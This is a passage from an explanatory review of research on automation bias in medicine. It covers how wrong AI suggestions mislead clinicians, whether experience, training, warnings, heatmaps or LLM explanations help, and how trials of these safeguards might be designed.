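| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 radiologists | Choose a BI-RADS category for mammograms | Right and wrong suggestions, nobody unaided | Accuracy 37 to 60 points lower with wrong suggestions |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | 20 radiology residents | Choose the next step in 15 written breast cases | Right and wrong estimates for the same cases, nobody unaided | 32 points lower for junior residents, 1 point for senior residents |
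| Leroy and colleagues | 21 clinicians | Decide on autism referrals from four records each | The same clinicians on other cases without the software | 62.5% correct with right suggestions, 40.0% with wrong ones, 66.7% without the software |
| Rosbach and colleagues | 28 pathology staff | Estimate tumour cells in 20 images | Their own unaided estimates two weeks earlier | 38 of 560 assessments went from right to wrong |
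| Baltay and colleagues | 51 school students | Find osteoarthritis in 50 knee X-rays | A session without AI, and their first answers | 59 of 2,550 readings went from right to wrong |
| Alberdi and colleagues | 39 mammogram readers | Decide whom to recall from 60 sets of mammograms | 19 of the 39 readers worked without CAD | Fewer cancers found with CAD, especially unmarked ones |

Part of the variation comes from the choice of measure, as in the earlier example of 200 cases. Judged by the original labels, students were right about 73% of the time when the AI was right and 48% when it was wrong, a gap of 25 points. Yet only 2.3% of all readings changed from right to wrong.

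The timing of the first judgement matters too. Experienced pathologists changed right answers to wrong ones in 6.8% of readings, compared with 2.3% for school students. This difference doesn't show that experience makes people more gullible. The pathologists gave their first answers two weeks before they saw the AI's, so some of their changes probably had nothing to do with the AI. The students gave theirs just before they saw the AI's, and their first answers were less often right, so they had fewer right answers to change.

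The tasks also differ in how easily a reader can see that the machine is wrong. In the written breast cases, a resident could compare the described findings with a risk estimate that was far too high or too low. A radiologist reading a mammogram must first find and interpret the shadow, and the boundary between two BI-RADS categories can be a matter of opinion. This difference is probably the main reason residents in their fourth or fifth year resisted wrong output so much better than radiologists with 15 years of practice.

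Trust could also have contributed. Dratsch and colleagues' system started with ten correct suggestions in a row, while the residents saw wrong estimates in about half of their cases and had good reason to stop trusting the system that produced them.

### Planted errors and working hospitals

The AI suggestions in these experiments were wrong far more often than a hospital would accept: for 30% of the mammograms in Dratsch and colleagues' main set and 30% of the knee X-rays. Researchers use such high error rates to get enough errors to study, but this can distort the results in both directions.

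A study whose machine errs more often than those used in practice exaggerates the total harm. If a wrong suggestion causes an extra error 30% of the time, a machine that is wrong in 30% of cases causes 90 extra errors per 1,000 cases, while one that is wrong in 3% causes nine. But the study may understate how readily people follow each wrong suggestion, because reviewers who see a machine fail repeatedly have reason to grow suspicious, while those who work with a better machine for months may check less.

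Results from real screening are more reassuring. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that radiologists in the MASAI trial found more cancers with AI support. Cancers that appeared between screenings numbered 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a difference that could be chance. If radiologists had been overlooking many cancers because the AI gave them a low score, the rate with AI should have been higher than the rate without it. The trial measured the whole process, so some radiologists may still have followed wrong output while the AI's help with other cases made up for it.

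The review concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single studies or studies with limited designs, which do not establish how large or lasting the harm is. That seems right. The experiments show that wrong output can mislead doctors, including very experienced ones, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often this happens in ordinary practice.

### How far experience protects

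Experience partly protects clinicians from following wrong output. It helped somewhat in the mammography, pathology and written-case experiments, and the results of the small autism study are consistent with this. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues cite a study of brain aneurysms in which the AI's false alarms made every group of readers more likely to suspect an aneurysm, but influenced inexperienced radiologists much more than senior specialists. Leroy and colleagues cite a study of wounds in which training and experience reduced but did not eliminate clinicians' agreement with wrong AI advice.

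One exception is the chest X-ray experiment by Gaube and colleagues, in which the advice affected radiologists' accuracy about as much as it affected the accuracy of doctors with less training in reading X-rays.

None of these studies could assign experience at random. Senior doctors are also older, more confident and more used to overruling others, and any of these could reduce their reliance on a machine. The studies also don't show clearly whether senior doctors are better at spotting errors or just less willing to take advice. Only the written-case experiment has good evidence that senior readers spot errors, and those readers were still in training.

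Lack of skill therefore explains some of the errors, particularly those of junior doctors. It cannot explain why radiologists with 15 years of experience chose the wrong category for more than half of the mammograms on which the AI was wrong, unless they would have misread many of them anyway. Instruction about AI is a separate safeguard from clinical experience, but in one trial included in *Augmentation or erosion?*, doctors who had received it still followed wrong advice.

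### A trial in a screening clinic

Breast screening programmes that use two readers could measure the effect of experience without much extra work. For each mammogram, a computer would randomly choose which reader sees the AI's output. The other would read the mammogram unaided, and neither would see the other's decision. When the AI turned out to be wrong, researchers could compare an aided and an unaided reading of the same case. Each patient would still have two readers.

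Researchers would record each reader's years in practice, the number of mammograms they read each year and their accuracy without AI. They could then separate reading skill from resistance to wrong output, which Dratsch and colleagues' experiment could not do. They would also need to record how many cases each reader had already seen that day, since a real backlog would test time pressure better than a countdown does. Biopsies and several years of follow-up would show which decisions were right.

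The trial would need roughly 350 wrong outputs per group to detect a 15-point difference between junior and senior readers in the harm done by wrong output, and more if readers within a group varied a lot. If the output were wrong for 3% of mammograms, each group would have to read nearly 12,000 of them, or about 400 for each of 30 readers. Several clinics could manage this together.

Most of those wrong outputs would be false alarms, because missed cancers are much rarer. If six women in every 1,000 have a detectable cancer and the AI fails to flag one in five of them, 1,000 mammograms contain about one such case, so each group would need nearly 300,000 mammograms to include 350. Researchers could study omission errors more practically by adding old mammograms with known cancers that the AI had missed to the readers' normal work. The readers would know that the clinic sometimes did this,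 but not which mammograms were tests.

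## What training changes

Experience takes years to build, but an employer can train a reviewer in days or weeks. If training prevents most errors, an employer who skips it shares the blame for reviewers' errors, and a trained reviewer has less of an excuse for making them. In 2010, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias and that simple practice does not overcome complacency. Training may still reduce errors, though, and by how much seems to depend on what it consists of.

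### Twenty hours of AI literacy

Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors from Pakistan who had already completed a 20-hour AI literacy course on what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied to this trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025). Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes. They could use conventional resources, and could consult or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendation for each case. Half of the doctors were offered unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors in three of the six.

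Doctors who were offered unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, and those who were offered flawed advice scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7 in the preprint, 9.1 to 18.9 in the version *NEJM AI* published in 2026).

The two averages are only 11.6 points apart. The adjusted figure is a statistical model's estimate of how far apart the groups would have been if they had been alike in other respects. With 22 doctors in each group, one group can easily have better diagnosticians by chance, and doctors who run out of time may leave different cases unfinished. Here the adjustment widened the gap, so by the model's estimate the group with flawed advice must have had some advantage that hid part of the harm. For example, if its doctors would have scored 2.4 points higher than the others given the same advice, the flawed advice must have lowered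 their scores by 14.0 points to leave them 11.6 behind.

The 14-point difference understates the effect of a wrong recommendation, because three of the flawed group's six cases came with sound advice. If the two groups did equally well on those, the whole difference came from the other three, where it averaged about 28 points. NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for doctors, reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. If the wrong advice had no effect on the rest, it lowered the scores of those who consulted ChatGPT by about 40 points per case.

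Scores also varied more in the group with flawed advice, with a standard deviation of 30.5 points compared with 19.7. Under the same assumption about the cases with sound advice, scores on the cases with flawed advice had a standard deviation of about 35 points. Wrong advice therefore seems to have made some answers much worse while barely affecting others.

These points measure the quality of an answer, not the number of patients misdiagnosed. Under the trial's registered plan, *Trust or Verify?* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025), doctors earned marks for plausible diagnoses, the findings that supported or opposed them, their top choice and the next steps, so a doctor who accepted one wrong diagnosis could lose marks in several categories. On the top choice alone, the groups scored 90.5% and 76.1%, an adjusted difference of 18.3 percentage points.

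Ignorance of AI is unlikely to explain these errors. The doctors had studied how to evaluate AI output, and they had other resources and an average of 12.5 minutes per case. According to a copy of the registration on MedPath, a website that lists clinical trials, the researchers intended trained doctors to be able to identify the errors in the AI output.

Yet the trial cannot show that the course was useless, because every doctor had taken it. Untrained doctors might have lost 14 points too, or 30. Every doctor also used AI, so the trial cannot show whether those given flawed advice did worse than they would have done alone.

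### What trained doctors gain from an LLM

The same group's earlier trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, did include doctors without AI. The researchers trained 60 doctors in Pakistan to use LLMs, then randomly gave half access to one and left the other half with only conventional resources. Among the 58 who finished, doctors with the LLM scored 71.4% and those without it scored 42.6%, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points (95% confidence interval 22.8 to 32.2). Both groups spent about ten minutes on each case. The LLM alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it.

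Both groups had received AI education, so the 27.5-point difference measures the benefit of having an LLM. The researchers may be right that doctors need AI education, but this comparison doesn't show whether it helps.

A comparison with untrained doctors requires a different trial. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave half of 50 doctors access to an LLM but no course of this kind. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* summarises their results and reports almost no benefit. In the table, the figures marked "about" come from adding or subtracting the published differences.

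| | Trained doctors in Pakistan | Goh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Score with conventional resources | 42.6% | 74% |
| Score with an LLM as well | 71.4% | 76% |
| Gain from access to the LLM (adjusted) | 27.5 points | 2 points |
| LLM alone, compared with conventional resources | about 39 points higher | 16 points higher |
| LLM alone, compared with doctors using it | 11.5 points higher | about 14 points higher |

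Trained doctors using the LLM closed roughly 70% of the gap between doctors using conventional resources and the LLM alone, while untrained doctors closed about an eighth. Training looks very effective by that measure, but doctors in both trials fell short of the LLM by a similar amount, and by that measure training seems to have changed little. The trials also differed in much besides training. Doctors working without an LLM scored 74% in one trial and 42.6% in the other, which took place in Pakistan, so the doctors there had far more to gain from any help.

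The two trials in Pakistan are more alike, and comparing them suggests that doctors given bad advice may have done no worse than doctors without AI. On the assumption used earlier, doctors in the flawed-advice group averaged about 62% on the three cases with wrong recommendations, while doctors without an LLM in the earlier trial averaged 42.6%. This comparison is only suggestive, since the doctors were different and the cases may have been too. The wrong recommendations could also have contained useful material, such as sensible next steps, that earned marks.

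### Warning people about errors

A warning takes far less time than a 20-hour course. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments that tested warnings. The participants, who were not doctors, diagnosed a fictitious disease from pictures of invented tissue samples by judging whether dark or light cells were more common. They had to pass a practice test first.

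An AI suggested an answer for each of the first 60 samples. It was right on 50 and wrong on the other ten, which all had the same mix of colours, such as 40% dark and 60% light. The researchers then asked participants to judge 25 more samples without the AI, to see whether they would keep making its mistake.

The researchers varied what they told people about the AI beforehand. In the first experiment, they told some students that 20% of its recommendations were wrong, others that 80% were correct, and a third group nothing about its accuracy. In the other two experiments, some participants read a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The table shows how often people misjudged the kind of sample on which the AI was wrong. The figures for the second experiment are averages across two versions of the task.

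| Experiment | What people were told | Errors with the AI on | Errors after it was switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 students) | 20% wrong | 13% | 7% |
| | 80% correct | 20% | 13% |
| | Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| 2 (198 people) | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3 (243 people) | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| | General warning, but no AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

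Vicente and Matute conclude that emphasising errors works better than emphasising accuracy, but the evidence for this is weak. Students who heard "20% wrong" made significantly fewer errors than those who heard nothing, though only in the second half of the AI phase. The difference between "20% wrong" and "80% correct" was not significant at any stage. The experiment supports telling people an error rate more strongly than it supports any particular wording.

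The general warning nearly halved errors in the second experiment, but it had almost no effect while the AI was on in the third, which repeated the procedure with new participants. People without the AI misjudged only 4% of the samples it got wrong, so nearly all the errors in the other groups came from following it. The AI raised the error rate on these samples by 31 percentage points, and the warning reduced that increase by about three points.

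The third experiment had more encouraging results after the AI was switched off. People who had used the AI without a warning still made significantly more errors than people who had never used it, while those who had been warned did not. Vicente and Matute take this as a sign that the warning protected people from learning the AI's mistake. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other, so the protection may be smaller than it seems.

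People also followed the AI without overestimating its accuracy. In the first experiment, students who had been told nothing estimated its error rate at 22.3% on average, closer to the true 16.7% than the other groups' estimates, yet they made the most errors. Skitka's students similarly obeyed their aid even though they underestimated its reliability. Vicente and Matute point out that the EU's AI Act expects users to understand a system's reliability, but this knowledge seems to help little unless it also changes how people treat each case.

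A warning could make people reject good advice. The first experiment found no sign of this, although the task was probably too easy to reveal it. Participants could see which colour was more common and hardly ever needed the AI's help. A doctor with an ambiguous scan cannot easily tell a right suggestion from a wrong one, so a general warning may make the doctor doubt both.

### Practice with a machine that fails

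People who have seen a machine fail may behave differently from people who have only heard that it can. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tested this with 24 engineering students, one of whom they later excluded. The students monitored a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The students could check its diagnosis by clicking on tank levels, flow rates and graphs.

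The researchers told every student that the aid could fail and that they should check it. For half the students, the aid worked perfectly throughout training. For the other half, it failed to raise an alarm for two of the ten training faults, and the experimenter told them afterwards how well they had detected the faults. All the students then faced 14 faults over 100 minutes. The aid missed the tenth and the thirteenth, and gave a wrong diagnosis for the last.

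When the aid missed a fault for the first time, 80% of the students who had only been told about failures made an omission error, compared with 18% of those who had experienced failures. These percentages represent about eight people and two people, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the difference is too large to explain by chance. The students who had experienced failures also checked the system more often during quiet periods, with about 19 clicks a minute compared with 14.

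By the second missed fault, the advantage had almost disappeared (18% against 22%). The students who had only been told about failures had now experienced one, and they improved immediately. Reviewers can evidently learn this lesson at work too, but in a hospital the missed error might harm a patient, so it is safer to learn it in training.

The same training did not reduce commission errors. When the aid gave its wrong diagnosis at the end, 74% of the students followed it, with almost equal numbers in each group. They had learned that the alarm could fail but had no experience of a false diagnosis. In an earlier experiment described by Bahner and colleagues, students who saw false diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not watch the system more closely when no alarm sounded. A radiologist who practises rejecting an AI's false alarms may therefore be no better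 at finding the cancers it fails to mark.

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, used the same kind of simulation to study how 88 engineering students responded to wrong diagnoses from the aid. All had passed a test in diagnosing faults without it. For half of them, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. It then diagnosed either five or 20 faults correctly before giving a final wrong diagnosis. Two of the 44 students who had seen the early failure followed the final wrong diagnosis, compared with nine of the 44 who had not.

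The number of correct diagnoses in between made no significant difference. Among students who worked through all 20, trust in the aid dropped sharply after the early failure and partly recovered, but they kept checking more thoroughly for the whole two hours. They looked at 97% of the information needed to verify a diagnosis, compared with 92% for students without an early failure. A single failure can therefore affect behaviour for at least one session, but neither experiment shows whether the effect lasts for months.

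Five of the 11 students who followed the final wrong diagnosis had opened every piece of information that contradicted it. Four of those five seemed to take in little or nothing of what they saw. An employer who trains people to open the right screens, and checks computer logs to confirm it, would count those four as careful reviewers. Training has to test whether people can say what the evidence shows as well as whether they looked at it.

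### Telling from showing

These experiments suggest that showing people a failure works better than telling them about one. In both spacecraft simulations, the students who made more errors had heard an explicit warning. Vicente and Matute's general warning worked in one experiment but barely in the next. The fuller explanation Skitka gave some students reduced only one of the two kinds of error.

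The evidence is less clear about a long course such as the one in Pakistan. Twenty hours leave room for a lot of practice, and FindATrial's *Measuring automation bias in doctors using AI for diagnosis* lists at least ten hours of instruction with hands-on practice as a condition of entry to the trial. But practice in using an LLM is different from practice in catching its errors. A doctor can spend hours writing better prompts and getting good answers, and this may do more to build trust in the LLM than to teach the doctor to check its output.

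Medical schools have begun to combine instruction with practice. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year medical students heard a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, then worked through cases with a chatbot and discussed them. The format seems sensible, but a pilot cannot show how the students would have done without the training.

Such courses need to be judged by what people do when the machine is wrong, and questionnaires are a poor measure of that. *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* describes a 12-month survey of 372 medical students that measured AI literacy and critical thinking by asking the students about themselves. But the airline pilots who shut down a healthy engine also gave the right answers on a questionnaire.

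### Losing the skill to check

Even a well-trained reviewer's skills can fade when a machine does the work, as Bainbridge warned. According to Medical Economics, Emanuel and his co-authors cite a loss of skill among endoscopists who had used AI during colonoscopies.

The best-known evidence is a 2025 Polish study that measured the adenoma detection rate. This is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. In colonoscopies done without AI, the rate fell from 28.4% before the clinics began using AI routinely to 22.4% afterwards, a drop of about a fifth.

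The study was observational, so the AI may not have caused the fall. Patients examined without AI in the later period could have had fewer adenomas to find, particularly if doctors tended to use AI for patients at higher risk. Doctors might also have been busier. Comparing these doctors with others who had no AI over the same months would help, because a change in patients or workload across the whole service should affect both groups.

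Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may have lost a habit rather than a skill. A doctor used to having suspicious areas marked on the screen may search less actively when the marks are missing, and could recover after a few days without them, whereas a doctor who can no longer recognise a flat adenoma needs retraining. Detection rates can't distinguish between these problems, but researchers could do so by showing doctors recorded colonoscopies and asking them to classify growths that someone else had already pointed out.

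Vicente and Matute's experiments show another way working with AI can damage a skill. Their participants had passed a test on the classification rule and could apply it almost perfectly. In the third experiment, unwarned participants who had classified 60 samples with a biased AI misjudged 24% of the affected samples when working without it, while participants who had never used it misjudged 6%. The unwarned AI users had started to learn the AI's mistake, and the warning did not stop those who received it from applying the same mistake to new, evenly mixed samples, which had no right answer.

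Anyone who blames a reviewer for poor judgement needs to know how good that judgement was before the employer introduced the AI. If it has declined since, an employer who never measured it or let the reviewer practise is partly at fault.

### A training programme

The evidence supports starting training with the task itself. Reviewers should show that they can do the task without the machine, as the students in the 2010 spacecraft experiment had to before they used the aid. Learning about AI will not make someone a useful check on its mammogram readings if they cannot read a mammogram alone. The test also provides a baseline for measuring any later loss of skill.

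A short briefing on the specific AI system should follow, covering its error rate and the kinds of cases it tends to get wrong. The AI in Vicente and Matute's study failed on only one kind of sample. A warning that named that kind might have worked much better than a general one, though they did not test this.

Most training time should go to practice with planted errors. A session of 40 cases might include 32 with correct output, four with a wrong suggestion and four in which the machine misses something. Trainees need both kinds of error because practice with one did not carry over to the other. After each case, they should find out whether they were right. They should sometimes have to explain which evidence they based their decision on, which would expose people who look at the evidence without taking it in.

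The score also has to count correct outputs that the trainee wrongly rejects, or a trainee who rejected everything would get full marks. A single session with only eight errors gives a rough score, so an employer should not fail anyone based on one session.

After training, reviewers would do some of their work without the AI and occasionally check output that contains a planted error. How often they need this practice is a guess, because none of these studies followed people for long enough. The employer also has to give them time to use what they have learned.

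### A trial of training itself

Neither trial in Pakistan randomly assigned the training. The experiments that did assign different kinds of instruction or practice used students or members of the public. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a later study by the group in Pakistan, tested a way of prompting doctors to check more carefully, but all 72 participants had already had AI training too.

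A better trial would randomly assign doctors to a general course on AI, to practice with planted errors for the same number of hours, or to a waiting list. One month and six months later, each doctor would diagnose some cases alone, some with correct AI output and some with wrong output. The researchers would rotate the cases so that each appeared equally often in all three conditions. They would have to use new cases each time and not tell doctors how many outputs were wrong.

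Researchers could subtract each group's errors without AI from its errors with wrong AI output. The difference would show how much the wrong output misled each group, apart from any general improvement in diagnosis. The cases with correct output would show whether training had made doctors too suspicious of the AI.

Suppose untrained doctors make the wrong diagnosis in 40% of cases where the AI output is wrong, and a good course reduces this to 25%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the trial would need about 150 such diagnoses in each group if they were all independent. But diagnoses by the same doctor tend to be alike. With six per doctor and a correlation of 0.2 between them, each group would need 300 diagnoses, or 50 doctors, making 150 doctors across three groups. Measuring the harm by subtracting the error rate without AI could require up to twice as many doctors,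 because that rate is also uncertain.

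## What information the reviewer needs

Training helps little if a reviewer has nothing to check the output against. A reviewer may lack four kinds of information, and can usually get only the first without help.

| What is missing | Example | Who could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about the patient | The dose of a blood thinner | The reviewer, if the hospital's records contain it |
| The machine's general error rate | It is wrong about 3% of mammograms at this clinic | The maker from its tests, or the hospital from its own results |
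| Its likely reliability in this case | A warning that the scan is too blurred to trust the result | The maker, or a hospital that runs a second system as a check |
| Its reasons | The part of the X-ray that led to the diagnosis | The maker |

Reviewers need access to the records they are expected to check. A doctor who doesn't open a patient's allergy record is at fault, unless the hospital keeps allergies in a system the doctor can't open. Reviewers also need to know what information the AI had. In the chest X-ray study by Agarwal and colleagues, the AI did not have the patient's clinical history. A radiologist who knows this can treat the history as new evidence, but only the maker or the hospital can explain what information the AI uses.

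Reviewers can't work out an AI's general error rate from their own experience. Estimating a rate of 3% to within one percentage point takes about 1,100 cases in which the true diagnosis is known, and a reviewer may never hear what happened to most patients. Reviewers who aren't told the rate have to guess it. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* describes experiments in which physicians were not told whether an AI had been validated. The researchers suspect the physicians assumed that it had been validated and made no errors. They did not test this, and students in Vicente and Matute's experiment who weren't told their AI's error rate guessed it fairly accurately.

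Even an exact error rate applies equally to every output, so it can help a reviewer decide how much time to spend checking but not which outputs to reject. Suppose a warning leads a doctor to reject ten more of every hundred wrong outputs and ten more of every hundred right ones. The doctor now trusts the machine less but is no better at spotting its errors. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a study of dermatologists, separates trust in a system from calibrated reliance on it. To tell whether reviewers have become better at spotting errors or only less trusting, researchers need to measure how often they accept right outputs as well as wrong ones.

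### Heatmaps of a biased model

Explanations are supposed to help reviewers spot errors by showing how the machine reached its answer. The US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make the logic of medical AI as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a randomised study, published in *JAMA* in 2023, in which Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations help clinicians spot errors.

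In the study, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read vignettes of patients with acute respiratory failure, each with a chest X-ray. They judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term lung disease). They did two vignettes without AI, then others with an AI's prediction. Some predictions came from a reasonably accurate model, and others from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over.

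According to The Hospitalist, 226 of the clinicians also saw explanations and 231 did not. The explanation was a heatmap, a layer of colour over the X-ray that marked the areas that most influenced the prediction. The table shows the accuracy figures from AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. Accuracy without AI was 73%.

| Percentage of diagnoses correct | Prediction alone | Prediction with heatmap |
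|---|---|---|
| Reasonably accurate model | 75.9 | 77.4 |
| Biased model | 61.7 | 63.9 |

Biased predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points without heatmaps and by 9.1 points with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. Accuracy was also slightly higher with heatmaps when the model was good, so the gap between good and biased models hardly changed (14.2 points without heatmaps and 13.5 with them). On this evidence, the heatmaps did little to help clinicians recognise a bad prediction.

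When the biased model predicted pneumonia from the patient's age, the heatmap colours covered features such as bones, which become less dense in old age, rather than the lungs. To recognise the bias from this, a clinician had to know that the colours marked what had influenced the model, notice that bone has no bearing on pneumonia, and realise that a model can use age as a shortcut. Two-thirds of the participants did not know that AI could be systematically biased by patients' characteristics. The heatmaps also showed only where the influential features were, so clinicians had to work out for themselves that a highlighted collarbone could indicate the patient's age.

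The researchers explained the model's predictions in a form that most clinicians were poorly prepared to interpret. It would be harsh to call the clinicians negligent, although some may have ignored an obvious oddity. A sentence such as "This prediction depends mainly on the patient's age" would have been much easier to use. But the maker could write that sentence only after discovering the bias, and at that point it should correct the model.

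A clinician who rejects a biased prediction still has to make the diagnosis. Participants working without AI were wrong about 27% of the time, so recognising the bias would not have prevented every error.

### Reasons that a doctor can check

Other studies of heatmaps have also found little benefit. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw which parts of the scan had influenced the prediction. The last increase was not significant.

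Some studies cannot show whether explanations expose the AI's errors, because they include only cases without errors. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, for example, tested only cases in which the AI's advice was correct. In such a study, an explanation that only made people trust the AI more would look like a success.

LLMs can give their reasons in words. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such explanations on 101 US radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 real cases from a short description and at least one scan. One group worked alone. Each of the other radiologists saw one of three kinds of GPT-4 output: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for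 each, or a step-by-step account of how GPT-4 reached its diagnosis. The researchers left GPT-4's errors in.

Radiologists who saw the LLM's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those working alone (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). Seeing only the diagnosis raised accuracy by 5.0 points and seeing the ranked list raised it by 2.5, but either gain could be due to chance. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians find and correct the LLM's errors.

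Their figures for wrong diagnoses give this explanation little support. When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists who saw its step-by-step reasoning gave the same wrong diagnosis 30.4% of the time. Those who saw a diagnosis without this reasoning did so 25.0% or 30.6% of the time, depending on whether the brief text beside it was accurate. The reasoning did not make radiologists noticeably better at rejecting wrong answers. Some of its benefit probably came from better advice, because GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it did not.

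The step-by-step group still did better when the researchers adjusted for whether the LLM was right. The advantage was no longer significant when they kept only the cases in which the LLM was right in every format or wrong in every format, but they point out that this analysis leaves out the cases where the format could have mattered most.

The most worrying result came from the ranked list, where radiologists gave the first diagnosis in 63% to 80% of the cases in which it was wrong. Doctors learn to consider alternatives to avoid settling on one diagnosis too early, but reading a machine's alternatives doesn't seem to replace thinking of their own. The comparison with other formats is rough, because GPT-4's first choice was wrong more often in the ranked list and the cases were partly different.

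An AI's explanation seems most useful when checking it takes less work than solving the whole problem. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites five experiments with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only under that condition. The arbiters in the British breast-screening study by Warren and colleagues, for example, could look at the exact spot the AI had marked. A heatmap over a collarbone gave clinicians no specific claim to check, so they still had to read the X-ray themselves. Makers should therefore design explanations around something reviewers can check quickly, such as a quoted line from the patient's record or the exact place where the AI detected a fracture.

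### A traffic light for each case

A maker or hospital could also estimate how likely the machine is to be right about a particular patient. The group in Pakistan tried this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They randomly divided 72 AI-trained physicians into two groups and gave them six vignettes with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had inserted clinically significant errors into three of the six recommendations.

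One group saw the recommendations alone. The second group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests at the top of the panel, and a numerical rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. The second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

According to the trial's registration, three LLMs rated their confidence in each recommendation. They were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 itself, so only two of them were independent of the model that had given the advice. The researchers averaged the ratings:

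m = (c₁ + c₂ + c₃) / 3

The light was red if m was below ChatGPT's accuracy on the medical tests, orange if m was above that but below 100%, and green only if all three models were 100% confident. A green recommendation still came with a standard safety warning. The table shows invented ratings, assuming a test accuracy of 90%.

| Confidence ratings | Average | Light |
|---|---|---|
| 95%, 92%, 60% | 82.3% | Red |
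| 98%, 98%, 75% | 90.3% | Orange |
| 97%, 97%, 97% | 97% | Orange |
| 100%, 100%, 100% | 100% | Green |

In the second row, one model gives a low confidence rating, but the other two outweigh it in the average. A doctor who saw all three ratings would notice the disagreement. The rule also compares two different things, because an LLM that reports 95% confidence is not necessarily right 95% of the time. If all three models usually gave high ratings, the light would almost never turn red.

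The system fails when all three models share an error. If each is 97% confident in a wrong recommendation, the light is orange, as it would be for most sound recommendations. If each is 100% confident, the light is green and the doctor has an extra reason to accept the error. Suppose each model misses 20% of wrong recommendations. If their failures are independent, all three will miss only 0.8% of them. But if 10% of wrong recommendations rest on a misconception that all three share, all three will miss about 10%, even though each model still misses 20% on its own.

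The traffic light probably worked better in the trial than it would in practice, because the researchers wrote the errors themselves. GPT-5.1 may have detected these errors when it rated the altered recommendations. An LLM's own mistakes are probably harder for it to detect, because it generated them as plausible answers, and other LLMs may have learned the same mistakes from similar text.

The trial also tested two kinds of information together, so it cannot show how much of the 7.6 points came from the traffic light and how much from ChatGPT's general accuracy. The earlier experiments on warnings suggest that a general figure has a limited effect, which would mean that most of the gain came from the traffic light. A third group shown only one of the two could have settled this. The published summary also doesn't give separate scores for sound and flawed recommendations, so it is unclear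 whether the doctors had become better at spotting errors or just more suspicious.

Doctors may also respond more strongly to a colour than to the number behind it. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. An AI gave its confidence in each finding and added a red triangle if that was 60% or higher. Radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start reported a finding 20% of the time when the AI's confidence was just below the threshold and 48% of the time when it was just above. The AI's confidence differed by only a few percentage points, and the researchers estimated that the triangle itself accounted for about 24 points of the jump. Anyone who designs a traffic-light display has to choose its thresholds carefully, since a small change in confidence that crosses a threshold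 can have a large effect on what people do.

A good signal could still save reviewers a lot of work. In the earlier example of a machine that is wrong 1% of the time, it took 1,000 minutes of checking to catch each error. Suppose a signal turns red for 100 of 1,000 outputs, including seven of the ten errors. Checking only the red outputs would take about 143 minutes per error caught. But three errors would not be marked red, and reviewers might take the absence of a red light as reassurance, as doctors did with unmarked mammograms. If a hospital tells its staff to concentrate on red cases, it accepts responsibility for most of the errors in the remaining cases.

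### Deciding before seeing the answer

A reviewer's own opinion is also information, and it is easily lost if the reviewer sees the AI's answer first. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested ways to protect it, which they call cognitive forcing. They analysed the answers of 199 online participants who looked at pictures of meals, identified the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly 75% of the time.

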